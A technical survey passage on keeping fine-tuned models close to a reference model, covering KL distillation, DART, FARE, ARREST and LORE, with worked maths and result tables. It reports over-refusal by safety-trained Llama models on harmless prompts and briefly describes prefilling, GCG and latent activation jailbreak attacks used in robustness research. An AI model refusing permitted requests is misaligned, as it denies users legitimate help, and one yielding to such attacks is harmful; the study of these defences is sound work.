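Each step uses a safety batch and a nominal batch. The safety batch might contain harmful requests paired with refusals, and it gives the safety loss in the usual way. The nominal batch contains ordinary inputs and needs no labels. Both the frozen reference model and the new model process it, and the developer adds the average KL divergence between their outputs, multiplied by λ:

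$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here p is the reference model's output distribution, q is the new model's, and x is a nominal input. The gradient step changes only the new model. The reference model requires an extra forward pass at each step and a second set of weights in memory. A developer can avoid the extra memory by computing the reference outputs in advance or, when training only LoRA updates, by switching the updates off to recover the reference model.

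At the very first step the two models are identical, so the KL divergence is zero and so is its gradient. Only the safety loss moves the weights. The penalty then grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. Suppose that moving the weights a distance d in some direction lowers the safety loss by sd and raises the average KL divergence by cd²/2, where c measures how strongly the movement affects outputs on nominal inputs. The total loss is lowest at

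$$d = \frac{s}{\lambda c}$$

Doubling λ halves the movement in that direction but never stops it. If c is close to zero, the movement hardly affects nominal outputs, and safety training can move the weights much further. Distillation therefore works best when the model can learn the safe behaviour through weight changes that don't affect its nominal outputs.

### Learning without Forgetting

In *Learning without Forgetting* (2016), Li and Hoiem used distillation to reduce forgetting when an image classifier learns new classes and its original training images are no longer available. Before training, they ran the old network on the new images and recorded its probabilities for the old classes. They then added output units for the new classes and trained the network to label the new images correctly while still giving the recorded probabilities for the old classes.

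Their distillation loss was a cross-entropy with the old network's probabilities as the target instead of a single correct label. This equals the KL divergence from the old network plus the entropy of the old network's output. Training doesn't change that entropy, so the cross-entropy and the KL divergence have the same gradient.

Li and Hoiem could use the new images for both purposes because the old and new classes had separate output units. A language model has only one set of outputs, so computing the distillation term on harmful requests would train it to keep answering them as the reference model did. Safety fine-tuning therefore needs a separate nominal batch for the distillation term.

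### A worked example

Suppose a classifier must choose between dog, wolf and fox. For one clean photograph of a dog, the reference model gives the probabilities (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). After some safety training, the new model gives (0.50, 0.20, 0.30). The KL divergence from the reference model to the new one, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.2} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.3} \approx 0.126$$

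Both models choose "dog", so accuracy has not changed. But the probability of "fox" has tripled, and moving another 0.11 from "dog" to "fox" would make the classifier mislabel the photograph. The distillation loss increases as the probabilities shift, even before the classifier makes an error.

To see how the loss corrects the model, write the new model's probabilities in terms of its logits z, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities:

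$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The logarithm of q_i is z_i minus the logarithm of the sum. Substituting this into the KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln p_i - \sum_i p_i z_i + \ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The first sum doesn't depend on the new model. The derivative of the rest with respect to z_i is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z_i} = q_i - p_i$$

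In the example, the gradient is (−0.2, 0, 0.2), so a gradient step raises the score for dog and lowers the score for fox. If training could change the logits directly with a step size of 1, the new probabilities would be about (0.58, 0.19, 0.23) and the divergence would fall from 0.126 to 0.060. Real training changes the weights, which all inputs share, so correcting the output for one photograph also affects the outputs for others.

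### The two directions of KL divergence

With the models in the other order, the example gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.1} \approx 0.161$$

The gradient also changes, to about (−0.25, −0.03, 0.28). The difference between the directions is modest here but becomes large when one model assigns almost no probability to an answer that the other still gives.

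If the reference model p refuses a harmless question once in 1,000 times and the new model q refuses it once in 10, KL(p‖q) is 0.100 nats and KL(q‖p) is 0.367. KL(q‖p) weights each answer by how often the new model gives it, so it heavily penalises new behaviour that was almost absent before, such as over-refusal.

Now suppose the reference model solves a problem by an unusual method one time in ten, and the new model does so only one time in 1,000. The figures swap, so KL(p‖q) is 0.367 and KL(q‖p) is 0.100. KL(p‖q), which puts the reference model first, heavily penalises the new model for losing something the reference model could do. If the new model's probability for that method fell to zero, KL(p‖q) would be infinite.

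This makes KL(p‖q) the natural choice for protecting old abilities. It is also easier to compute for language models, because the developer can collect inputs and answers once and use them throughout training, whereas KL(q‖p) over whole answers requires fresh answers from the new model as it changes.

Developers can adjust how much the less likely answers affect the loss by dividing both models' logits by a temperature T before the softmax. A value above 1 flattens the probabilities. For example, T = 2, the value Li and Hoiem used, turns the reference output in the worked example into (0.52, 0.28, 0.20). This can help when the reference model is so confident that its smaller probabilities would otherwise hardly affect the loss. The gradient shrinks by a factor of roughly T², so developers commonly multiply the loss by T² to keep λ comparable across temperatures.

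### Distillation for language models

A language model gives a probability distribution over the next word piece, or token, at every position. For a prompt x and an answer y, the distillation loss adds up the divergences along the answer:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here y_{<t} is the part of the answer before position t. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text uses only the token that came next. Distillation also uses the reference model's probabilities for all the alternatives, so each position provides much more information about what to preserve.

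If the reference model generated the answers, the expected sum equals the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers. If a person or another model wrote them, the sum compares the two models only on text that both might be unlikely to generate.

The divergence over whole answers also limits how much performance can fall. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the average of any score between 0 and 1 differs between the two models by at most

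$$\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

An average divergence of 0.02 nats per answer therefore limits the loss on any such score over the same prompts to 10 percentage points. This guarantee weakens quickly for long answers. A divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.5 nats over 500 tokens, which allows a loss of up to 50 points. Actual losses may be far smaller, but a low divergence per token does not rule out a serious decline in long reasoning.

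### Three uses of KL divergence

Several training methods include a KL term, and not all of them preserve the reference model's behaviour.

| Method | Inputs | Outputs compared |
|---|---|---|
| Output distillation | Ordinary inputs | The reference model's and the new model's, on the same input |
| TRADES | Clean images and attacked versions of them | The new model's on the clean image and on the attacked one |
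| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | All prompts used in the training | The new model's and the reference model's, on answers the new model writes |

The KL term in TRADES compares the model's own outputs on clean and attacked images and involves no reference model. A classifier that gave every image the same probabilities would make the term zero. Only the loss on correct labels prevents this, so preserving accuracy depends entirely on that loss. The KL term can even harm clean accuracy, because training can reduce the term by moving the output on a clean image towards a wrong output on the attacked version.

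In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the penalty subtracted from the reward is β times KL(q‖p), where q is the new model and p is the reference model. This penalty applies to every training prompt, including those on which the developer wants a different answer. Without other limits, the optimal new model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^{r/β}, where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reference model refuses a harmful request 10 per cent of the time, and refusal earns a reward of 1 and compliance 0, the optimal new model refuses only 45 per cent of the time with β = 0.5, but over 99.9 per cent of the time with β = 0.1. Output distillation does not counteract safety training in this way as long as its nominal inputs contain no harmful requests.

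A developer can also use KL divergence to preserve safety while teaching a model an ordinary task, as in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026).

### Distilling CLIP on attacked images

PMG-AFT, an early use of output distillation for the robustness of CLIP, comes from the CVPR 2024 paper *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*. It builds on TeCoA, which fine-tunes CLIP to match attacked images with the correct captions. PMG-AFT adds two terms to that loss:

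$$L = L_{\text{robust}} + \alpha L_{\text{general}} + \beta L_{\text{clean}}$$

L_general is the distillation term, and L_clean is a further regularisation term. Unusually, L_general puts the new model first in the KL divergence and compares the two models' outputs on attacked images instead of clean ones.

CLIP was fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, with ε = 1/255, then tested for accuracy on 16 datasets, 15 of which were not used for fine-tuning. The original CLIP's average clean accuracy was 59.98 per cent.

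| α (distillation) | β | Average clean accuracy (%) | Average robust accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy on TinyImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 46.99 | 26.96 | 19.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 58.28 | 28.44 | 6.64 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 53.37 | 31.28 | 18.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.71 | 31.95 | 14.84 |
| 2 | 1 | 57.20 | 29.45 | 6.25 |

The distillation term alone recovered 11.29 of the 13 points of clean accuracy that TeCoA had lost. Average robust accuracy also rose slightly, but it improved on nine datasets and fell on seven, including a drop of almost two thirds on TinyImageNet. One plausible reason for the drops is that the distillation term trains the new model to copy the original CLIP's poor outputs on attacked images. With β fixed at 1, raising α from 0.5 to 2 steadily improved clean accuracy but cut robust accuracy on TinyImageNet from 18.75 to 6.25 per cent. The table has no run with L_clean alone, so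 it can't show how much distillation adds to that term.

The benefit also depends on the training data. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 instead, PMG-AFT averaged 56.68 per cent clean accuracy, less than one point above TeCoA's 55.95, although its average robust accuracy was 26.06 per cent compared with TeCoA's 21.35. Each pass through the data took 377 seconds with PMG-AFT and 253 with TeCoA.

The experiments also compared KL divergence with the squared distance between output probabilities, with both extra terms in use. KL gave 55.71 per cent clean accuracy and 31.95 per cent robust accuracy, while squared distance gave 48.21 and 27.23 per cent. The squared-distance results were close to TeCoA's, perhaps only because squared differences between probabilities are small, so the same coefficient pulled the new model less strongly towards the original. The two versions that matched internal features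 also did worse than matching outputs with KL.

### Distilling a frozen model on clean images

The original model is a better teacher when it is given the clean version of each image. *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in a method called DART. Domain adaptation trains a classifier for one kind of image, such as webcam pictures, using unlabelled images of that kind and labelled images of another, such as product photographs. DART freezes a classifier already adapted in this way and uses it as the teacher to train a robust student with the same architecture.

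Let x be a clean image and x′ its attacked version. DART's loss for each image is

$$w(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x), q(x')\big) + w(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x), q(x)\big) + \mathrm{MSE}$$

The first term trains the student to give the teacher's clean-image answer on the attacked image. The second preserves that answer on the clean image, and the third, a mean squared error, matches the two models' internal features on the clean image. The KL terms use a temperature of 2. The weight w(x) is 1 minus the teacher's entropy, which is scaled to equal 1 for a uniform output. An output of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) has a weight of 0.27 and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has a weight of 0.90, so the student learns less from the teacher's uncertain outputs.

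The student can be wrong on a clean image only if the teacher is wrong or the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the teacher's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. The same reasoning works for attacked images if we compare the student's answer on the attacked image with the teacher's answer on the clean one. Huang, Fu and colleagues built their theory on a more general form of this inequality.

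They tested DART on Office-31, a set of photographs of office objects, starting from several ordinary domain adaptation methods. The results below are for CDAN, one of those methods. I-FGSM is an iterative gradient attack similar to PGD, and AutoAttack is a stronger combination of four attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under I-FGSM (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
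| CDAN, the teacher | 88.2 | 34.7 | 12.5 |
| CDAN with adversarial training | 69.9 | 59.1 | 25.8 |
| CDAN with a TRADES-style loss | 78.8 | 63.9 | 32.8 |
| CDAN with DART | 88.0 | 87.4 | 84.9 |

An ablation on two of the six Office-31 tasks separated the terms. On those tasks the teacher's average clean accuracy was 82.8 per cent.

| Loss terms in use | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
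|---|---|---|
| All | 82.7 | 82.0 |
| Without KL on clean images | 76.5 | 62.5 |
| Without feature matching on clean images | 76.6 | 65.5 |
| Without either clean-image term | 66.4 | 54.3 |
| Without the attacked-image term | 78.9 | 34.7 |

Removing both clean-image terms lowered clean accuracy by 16.3 points, so matching the teacher on clean images was essential to preserving performance. Matching also improved accuracy under attack. In the last row, clean accuracy fell by 3.9 points, which is odd because a student that starts as a copy of the teacher and trains only to match it should lose almost nothing. Either the student did not start as an exact copy or training was unstable, so the other differences may be imprecise too.

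The robustness figures need more caution than the clean-accuracy figures. DART's training and test sets contain the same target images, and the adversarially trained networks that Yang and colleagues tested were far more robust on training images than on new ones. On one Office-31 task, DART's accuracy was 94.1 per cent on clean images and 94.7 per cent under I-FGSM, so the attack was clearly not finding the worst disturbances. AutoAttack was far more effective on DomainNet, a much larger collection. In adapting from infographics to photographs, it reduced DART's accuracy from 49.3 to 8.6 per cent, while SRoUDA, an earlier method, had 22.1 per cent under the same attack.

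Clean performance also fell more on some other datasets. On VisDA-2017, where the classifier must adapt from synthetic to real images, DART lowered the clean accuracy of the best teacher from 83.7 to 80.1 per cent. On Amazon product reviews, it fell from 93.7 to 90.7 per cent.

### Latent adversarial training of language models

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) combined distillation with attacks on a language model's internal activations. Attacking activations is faster than searching for a prompt that defeats the model's refusals, because activations are continuous and an attacker can use gradients directly, while text changes in discrete steps.

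Each training step begins with a harmful request. The attacker searches for small changes to the activations at several layers that make a harmful answer more likely and a refusal less likely. With those changes in place, training adjusts the weights to make the refusal more likely again. A separate loss on harmless prompts, computed without any attack, preserves ordinary behaviour. For Llama 3, this loss was the KL divergence from the original model to the new one on UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, and for Llama 2 it was the ordinary fine-tuning loss on UltraChat's answers.

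The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A prefilling attack starts the model's answer with compliant words, and GCG adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt.

| Training | MMLU (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | Success of prefilling attacks (%) | Success of GCG attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 100.0 | 48.8 | 19.7 |
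| Refusal training | 63.9 | 100.0 | 13.5 | 3.9 |
| Refusal training with latent attacks | 61.3 | 99.8 | 6.8 | 0.9 |

The attacks improved robustness but lowered MMLU scores by about 2.5 points. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the KL term generally worked better than fine-tuning on the UltraChat answers. They suggested that a capable model can be better than the answers in the dataset, so training on those answers makes it worse. Their tables can't test the claim, because the loss and the model changed together and the tables include no run without a preservation term.

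A later evaluation found a much larger loss of performance. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) compared latent adversarial training with its own method, which trains a model on statements about personality. After latent adversarial training, Llama-3's score fell from 63.0 to 61.3 per cent on MMLU, and from 75.4 to 45.8 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The trained model also refused 99.6 per cent of the prompts in a hard version of OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests that look harmful.

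Le and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method and did not say which preservation loss the model used. The MMLU score matches the one in Sheshadri and colleagues' table, which suggests that the Llama 3 model was trained with the same recipe. Their Llama-2 results fit the original paper less well. The trained model answered only 13 per cent of harmless requests, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues had measured 96 per cent on a different set. The refusal rate on OR-Bench is also hard to interpret without a figure for the original model, especially as Le and colleagues' own method refused 97.3 per cent. The fall on GSM8K is the most informative result, because it is measured against the original model and involves a skill that MMLU largely misses.

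*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes both the attack and the distillation term. Its attacker learns several changes to the activations at once, and training rewards it for making them strong and different from one another, so that the model learns to resist more kinds of harmful behaviour. On harmless prompts, the new model must match the original model's token probabilities on the original model's own answers. The attacker's changes are applied to the new model during this matching, but not to the original. The paper reports better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusals or a loss of general ability. However, its KL formula omits harmless prompts with no attack, so it preserves the model's behaviour on them only indirectly.

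### Where output distillation fails

An average over nominal data gives little weight to rare skills. Suppose one nominal prompt in 1,000 needs such a skill, and safety training causes a divergence of 2 nats on those prompts. This adds only 0.002 nats to the average. With 32 prompts per batch, 97 per cent of batches would contain no example of the skill. This may explain the fall on GSM8K, since ordinary conversation contains little multi-step arithmetic, but no one has shown that adding maths prompts to the KL term would have prevented it. A developer can sample important skills more often, although this requires knowing in advance which skills are at risk.

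The term also copies the reference model's mistakes. If the reference model misclassifies a clean photograph, the term penalizes the new model for any other answer. In Huang, Fu and colleagues' experiments, the student's clean accuracy closely followed the teacher's, and training the teacher with the true labels raised both. DART's entropy weight reduces the influence of uncertain answers but not that of confident errors. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models*, distilled CLIP into smaller classifiers on both clean and altered images, and kept an altered image only if CLIP still classified it correctly. This stricter check needs correct labels, which are easy to get for photographs of objects but much harder to get for open-ended conversation.

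Some prompts can appear in both batches, or in the nominal batch when they belong in the safety batch. On such a prompt the two losses want different answers. Let y be the distribution that safety training aims for. The gradient of the safety cross-entropy is q − y and that of the distillation term is λ(q − p), so the total is zero when

$$q = \frac{y + \lambda p}{1 + \lambda}$$

The new model's output probabilities are a weighted average of the reference model's and those in the safety data. If the reference model refuses a harmful request 10 per cent of the time and the safety data contain only refusals, then with λ = 1 the new model refuses 55 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.1, it still complies 8 per cent of the time, so a user who asks repeatedly will soon get a harmful answer.

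DART avoids this conflict because the right answer for an attacked image is the teacher's answer for the clean one, so its robustness and preservation terms have the same target. A harmful request has no clean version whose answer the model could copy, so developers of language models have to remove harmful requests from the nominal data. Borderline requests, like the toxicologist's question about a poison, are harder to handle. If developers remove them too, the preservation loss doesn't prevent the model from refusing them all, but leaving them in preserves the reference model's answers, including any unsafe ones.

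## Matching internal representations, as a penalty or a constraint

Output distillation compares two models only on the outputs in the loss, such as the probabilities of a fixed list of classes. That is a poor fit for an image encoder like CLIP, because captioning systems, search engines and chatbots that its developer may not know about use its embeddings as inputs. The alternative is to keep the embeddings of ordinary images close to the reference model's, so that these systems keep receiving nearly the same inputs.

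### One encoder, many systems

If adversarial fine-tuning changes CLIP's embeddings, developers have to retrain the part of LLaVA that takes them as input, along with the corresponding part of every other system that uses the encoder. An encoder whose embeddings hardly change can replace the original without retraining.

TeCoA, the supervised method that PMG-AFT extends, does not protect embeddings in this way, because its loss depends only on how they compare with the captions for the training classes. In an embedding of three numbers, for example, the first two might separate dogs from cats and the third might separate forests from lakes in satellite pictures. Training with a loss on dog and cat captions could change the third number freely, whereas a loss on the whole embedding would penalize that change.

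Schlarmann and colleagues compared TeCoA with FARE, which matches whole embeddings, by replacing only the encoder in LLaVA-1.5. Each score below is the mean of two captioning and two question-answering tests. The scores are not percentages, because captioning scores can exceed 100.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean images | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
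| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

When trained at 4/255, TeCoA lost 21 points on clean images, while FARE lost about 11 and was more robust. FARE also kept more clean performance in OpenFlamingo, but there the FARE version trained at 2/255 was less robust than TeCoA against the stronger attack, scoring 11.9 compared with 13.3.

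### How FARE protects clean images

Let φ₀ be the reference encoder and φ_θ the encoder in training. For an image x, the FARE loss is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi_\theta(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

At each training step, Schlarmann and colleagues use ten steps of PGD to search for the attacked image whose embedding lies furthest from the clean image's original embedding, then update the model to pull that embedding back. They fine-tuned CLIP for two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2 per cent of the computing used to train it originally.

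The loss has no separate term for clean images. It protects them only because δ = 0 is one of the permitted disturbances, so a clean embedding cannot have moved further than the worst attacked one:

$$\big\|\phi_\theta(x)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2 \le L_{\text{FARE}}(x)$$

If the loss reached zero, every clean embedding would be unchanged. FARE lost 17 points of ImageNet accuracy at 4/255, so its loss did not reach zero.

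Moving the clean embedding can even reduce the loss when the loss is above zero. Suppose an embedding is a single number. The reference encoder gives a clean photograph the value 0, and attacks can push it to any value from 0 to 10, so the loss is 10² = 100. If training shifts these values down by 5, the attacked embeddings run from −5 to 5 and the loss falls to 25. But the clean embedding has moved from 0 to −5, so every system that relied on the old value now gets a different one.

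### Representation matching in classifiers

Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, in *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* (ICCV 2023), used a similar loss for ordinary classifiers, for which labels are available. Their method, ARREST, starts with a classifier trained on clean images and fine-tunes it on attacked ones with

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big) + \lambda\, d\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\,h_0(x)\big)$$

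The first term is the cross-entropy on the correct label. In the second term, h is the representation just before the final classification layer, and d is 1 minus the absolute cosine similarity, so it depends only on the angle between two representations. Like FARE's loss, the second term compares the new model's representation of the attacked image with the reference model's representation of the clean image.

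ARREST also uses noisy replay, which depends directly on clean images. For each clean image, it measures the angle between the new representation and the original. If the angle exceeds a limit, such as 30 degrees, the training step uses a copy of the image with random noise instead of the attacked version. Suzuki and colleagues used noisy replay only in the first 10 of 20 passes through the data. When they tried unaltered images instead of noisy ones, robustness did not improve.

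The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255. The last column is the cosine similarity between the new and original representations of clean test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, the reference model | 95.37 | 0 | 1 |
| Adversarial training from scratch | 87.14 | 44.04 | 0.255 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 87.54 | 48.74 | 0.753 |
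| Fine-tuning with representation matching | 88.52 | 50.20 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with noisy replay | 88.94 | 48.63 | 0.764 |
| ARREST (matching and replay) | 90.24 | 50.20 | 0.901 |

Matching and replay together recovered 2.7 points of clean accuracy compared with plain adversarial fine-tuning, but ARREST was still five points below the reference model. Noisy replay improved clean accuracy more than matching did while hardly changing representational similarity, so similarity is only a rough guide to accuracy.

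Suzuki and colleagues also tried matching the model's final outputs instead of its representations. This gave a clean accuracy of 87.45 per cent, no better than plain fine-tuning. In the PMG-AFT experiments on CLIP, by contrast, output matching did better than feature matching. The two studies used different models and losses, and such comparisons depend on how well each method's coefficient is tuned, so neither method is clearly better in general.

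Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, in *Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement* (AAAI 2025), found a possible weakness in ARREST. They tracked the distance between a fine-tuned model's features for clean images and for attacked versions of them. A robust model should give both nearly the same features, but the distance grew during plain adversarial fine-tuning, representation matching and ARREST. They reported a distance of 0.453 for ARREST and 0.236 for plain fine-tuning. They attribute the gap to certain features that attacks easily disturb and that fine-tuning fails to remove.

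Some of this growth may come from the choice of measure. Zhou and colleagues used the largest difference in any single feature, which increases if all features become larger, whereas ARREST's loss controls only the direction of the feature vector. Despite the wider gap, ARREST was slightly more accurate than plain fine-tuning under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with both networks they tested.

Their own method, AFD, adds two linear layers after the features. Training makes the first layer's output predict the most likely wrong class, and pushes the second layer's output away from these misleading features and towards the reference model's clean features. The second layer can then be merged into the classifier, so the finished model is no slower. On CIFAR-10 with the larger network, AFD had higher accuracy under AutoAttack than ARREST (51.62 per cent against 49.45) but slightly lower clean accuracy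 (88.08 against 88.42). On Tiny-ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 16.67 to 19.13 per cent and clean accuracy fell from 65.07 to 63.89. A developer who cares most about nominal performance would therefore have little reason to prefer AFD.

### LORE's limit on clean embeddings

Noisy replay works like a switch, which is either on or off for each image. LORE instead sets an explicit limit on how far each clean embedding may move and adjusts the pressure on the encoder to meet it. Khodabandeh and colleagues kept FARE's loss as the objective and added a constraint:

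$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L_{\text{FARE}}(x)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \big\|\phi_\theta(x)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2 \le \rho\,\big\|\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The constraint applies to almost every image x. With ρ = 0.1, a clean embedding may move by up to √0.1 (about 32 per cent) of its original length. Lowering ρ keeps the encoder closer to the reference model but leaves less room for robustness.

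Plain gradient descent has no way to enforce such a limit, so LORE uses a Lagrangian, which adds the constraint to the loss with an adjustable weight called a multiplier:

$$\max_\omega\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[L_{\text{FARE}}(x)+\lambda_\omega(x)\Big(\big\|\phi_\theta(x)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2-\rho\,\big\|\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2\Big)\Big]$$

The bracket after λ is positive when an image violates its limit and negative when the image is within it. Training updates the encoder's weights θ to minimize the whole expression and the multiplier's weights ω to maximize it. The multiplier therefore rises for images that violate their limits and falls for the others. A higher multiplier penalizes an image's clean drift more heavily in the next encoder updates.

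A single multiplier for all images would enforce the limit only on average, so small drift on some images could offset large drift on others. LORE instead computes a multiplier for each image with a small two-layer network that takes the image's reference embedding as input. The softplus function, ln(1 + eˢ), then converts the network's output s into a positive multiplier. In Khodabandeh and colleagues' comparison, a shared multiplier gave similar clean accuracy but clearly lower robust accuracy. Training took only slightly longer with the network (551 seconds for 50 iterations) than with a shared multiplier (533 seconds).

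For each batch of images, training alternates between the two sets of weights:

1. PGD finds a disturbance for each image.
2. Five gradient steps update the encoder while the multiplier network stays fixed.
3. One gradient step updates the multiplier network.

### Two multiplier updates

To illustrate the third step, suppose there is one image and the multiplier is λ = ln(1 + eˢ), where s is a single number. The slope of λ with respect to s is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose also that the squared length of the reference embedding is 100 and ρ = 0.1, so the clean embedding may move by a squared distance of up to 10. Let the learning rate be 0.1 and let s start at 0, which gives λ ≈ 0.693 and a slope of 0.5.

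After the first five encoder steps, the squared distance is 16. The constraint is violated by 6, so the update is

$$s \leftarrow 0 + 0.1\times 6\times 0.5 = 0.300,\qquad \lambda = \ln(1+e^{0.300}) \approx 0.854$$

Clean drift now counts for more in the encoder's loss. Suppose the next five steps bring the squared distance down to 7, which is 3 below the limit. The slope at s = 0.3 is 0.574, so

$$s \leftarrow 0.300 + 0.1\times(-3)\times 0.574 \approx 0.128,\qquad \lambda \approx 0.759$$

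The multiplier falls again, and the encoder can put more weight on robustness. Softplus never reaches zero, so some pressure on clean drift remains. In the real network, images share weights, so an update for one image also changes the multipliers of images with similar embeddings. The limit is therefore only approximate for any particular image. In training at 4/255, the distances started widely spread and settled mostly below the limit.

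### What the limit guarantees

Khodabandeh and colleagues proved that if an image meets the constraint, the cosine similarity between its embedding and any caption's changes by at most

$$2\sqrt{\rho}$$

The proof adds the effects of a change in direction and a change in length, each at most √ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.63, which is very loose for a quantity that ranges from −1 to 1.

A direct calculation gives a bound about half as large. If an embedding moves by at most 0.316 of its length, the angle between the old and new embeddings is at most arcsin(0.316) ≈ 18.4°. Scaled to length 1, the two embeddings are at most 2 sin(9.2°) ≈ 0.32 apart, and no cosine similarity can change by more than that.

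Even the tighter bound cannot guarantee that a classification stays the same. Suppose a photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with "dog" and 0.25 with "wolf". Under the published bound, each similarity may change by up to 2√ρ, so the order is guaranteed only if 4√ρ is less than 0.03. That requires ρ to be below about 0.00006, more than a thousand times smaller than the value used. The bound covers the worst case, drift directly away from one caption and towards another. Actual drift may do far less damage, so the effect on accuracy has to be measured by experiment.

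### Results on CLIP

Before fine-tuning, the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP had an average clean accuracy of 64.0 per cent on the 13 datasets not used in training. After fine-tuning against attacks of strength 4/255, it averaged 50.2 per cent with LORE and 44.7 per cent with FARE. When Khodabandeh and colleagues attacked the encoders at the same strength, LORE averaged 22.5 per cent and FARE 18.2 per cent. LORE's advantage in clean accuracy grew with the strength of the training attacks, from half a point at 1/255 to 13 points at 10/255.

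These averages hide large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Original, clean (%) | FARE, clean (%) | LORE, clean (%) | FARE, attacked (%) | LORE, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (everyday objects) | 97.2 | 85.6 | 90.4 | 46.1 | 56.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.7 | 55.9 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 27.4 |
| Oxford Pets | 87.5 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 16.2 | 25.5 |
| Flowers | 66.3 | 36.1 | 39.7 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
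| Cars | 59.6 | 36.5 | 40.1 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 46.1 | 15.7 | 17.7 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| PCAM (tissue slides) | 62.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 45.2 | 48.4 |

LORE lost seven points on STL-10 but 28 on EuroSAT, where accuracy fell from 46.1 to 17.7 per cent. Even when trained at only 1/255, LORE reached just 29.9 per cent on EuroSAT. A likely reason is that training enforced the limit on embedding movement only for ImageNet photographs, so the embeddings of satellite images, which look very different, could move further.

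PCAM has two classes, so a classifier that gave every image the same answer would score 50 per cent. It would also be almost immune to attack, so LORE's 48.4 per cent under attack is no evidence of robustness. Both encoders have become useless for PCAM. Excluding it lowers LORE's average under attack from 22.5 to 20.3 per cent and FARE's from 18.2 to 15.9, so LORE still leads.

### Why LORE does better than FARE

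Surprisingly, LORE is more robust than FARE as well as more accurate on clean images. A constraint only rules out some encoders, so it cannot reduce the lowest achievable robust loss. The gain in robustness must come from how training proceeds or how well the encoder generalizes to new images. Khodabandeh and colleagues argue that the constraint steers training away from poor solutions that FARE reaches.

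They also tested the simpler remedy of adding a fixed penalty on clean drift to FARE's loss:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x)+\lambda\,\big\|\phi_\theta(x)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The comparison varied λ for the penalty and ρ for LORE, with training at 2/255 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. LORE had the better Pareto frontier, with higher robust accuracy at similar or higher clean accuracy. The multiplier's advantages over a fixed λ are that it can differ between images and change during training.

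But part of LORE's lead over FARE may come from extra training updates. LORE updates the encoder five times per batch, and Khodabandeh and colleagues gave FARE the same number of passes through the data and the same learning rate. If FARE made its usual single update per batch, LORE made five times as many. In their own tests, LORE became more accurate and more robust when they raised the number of updates per batch from one to three or five.

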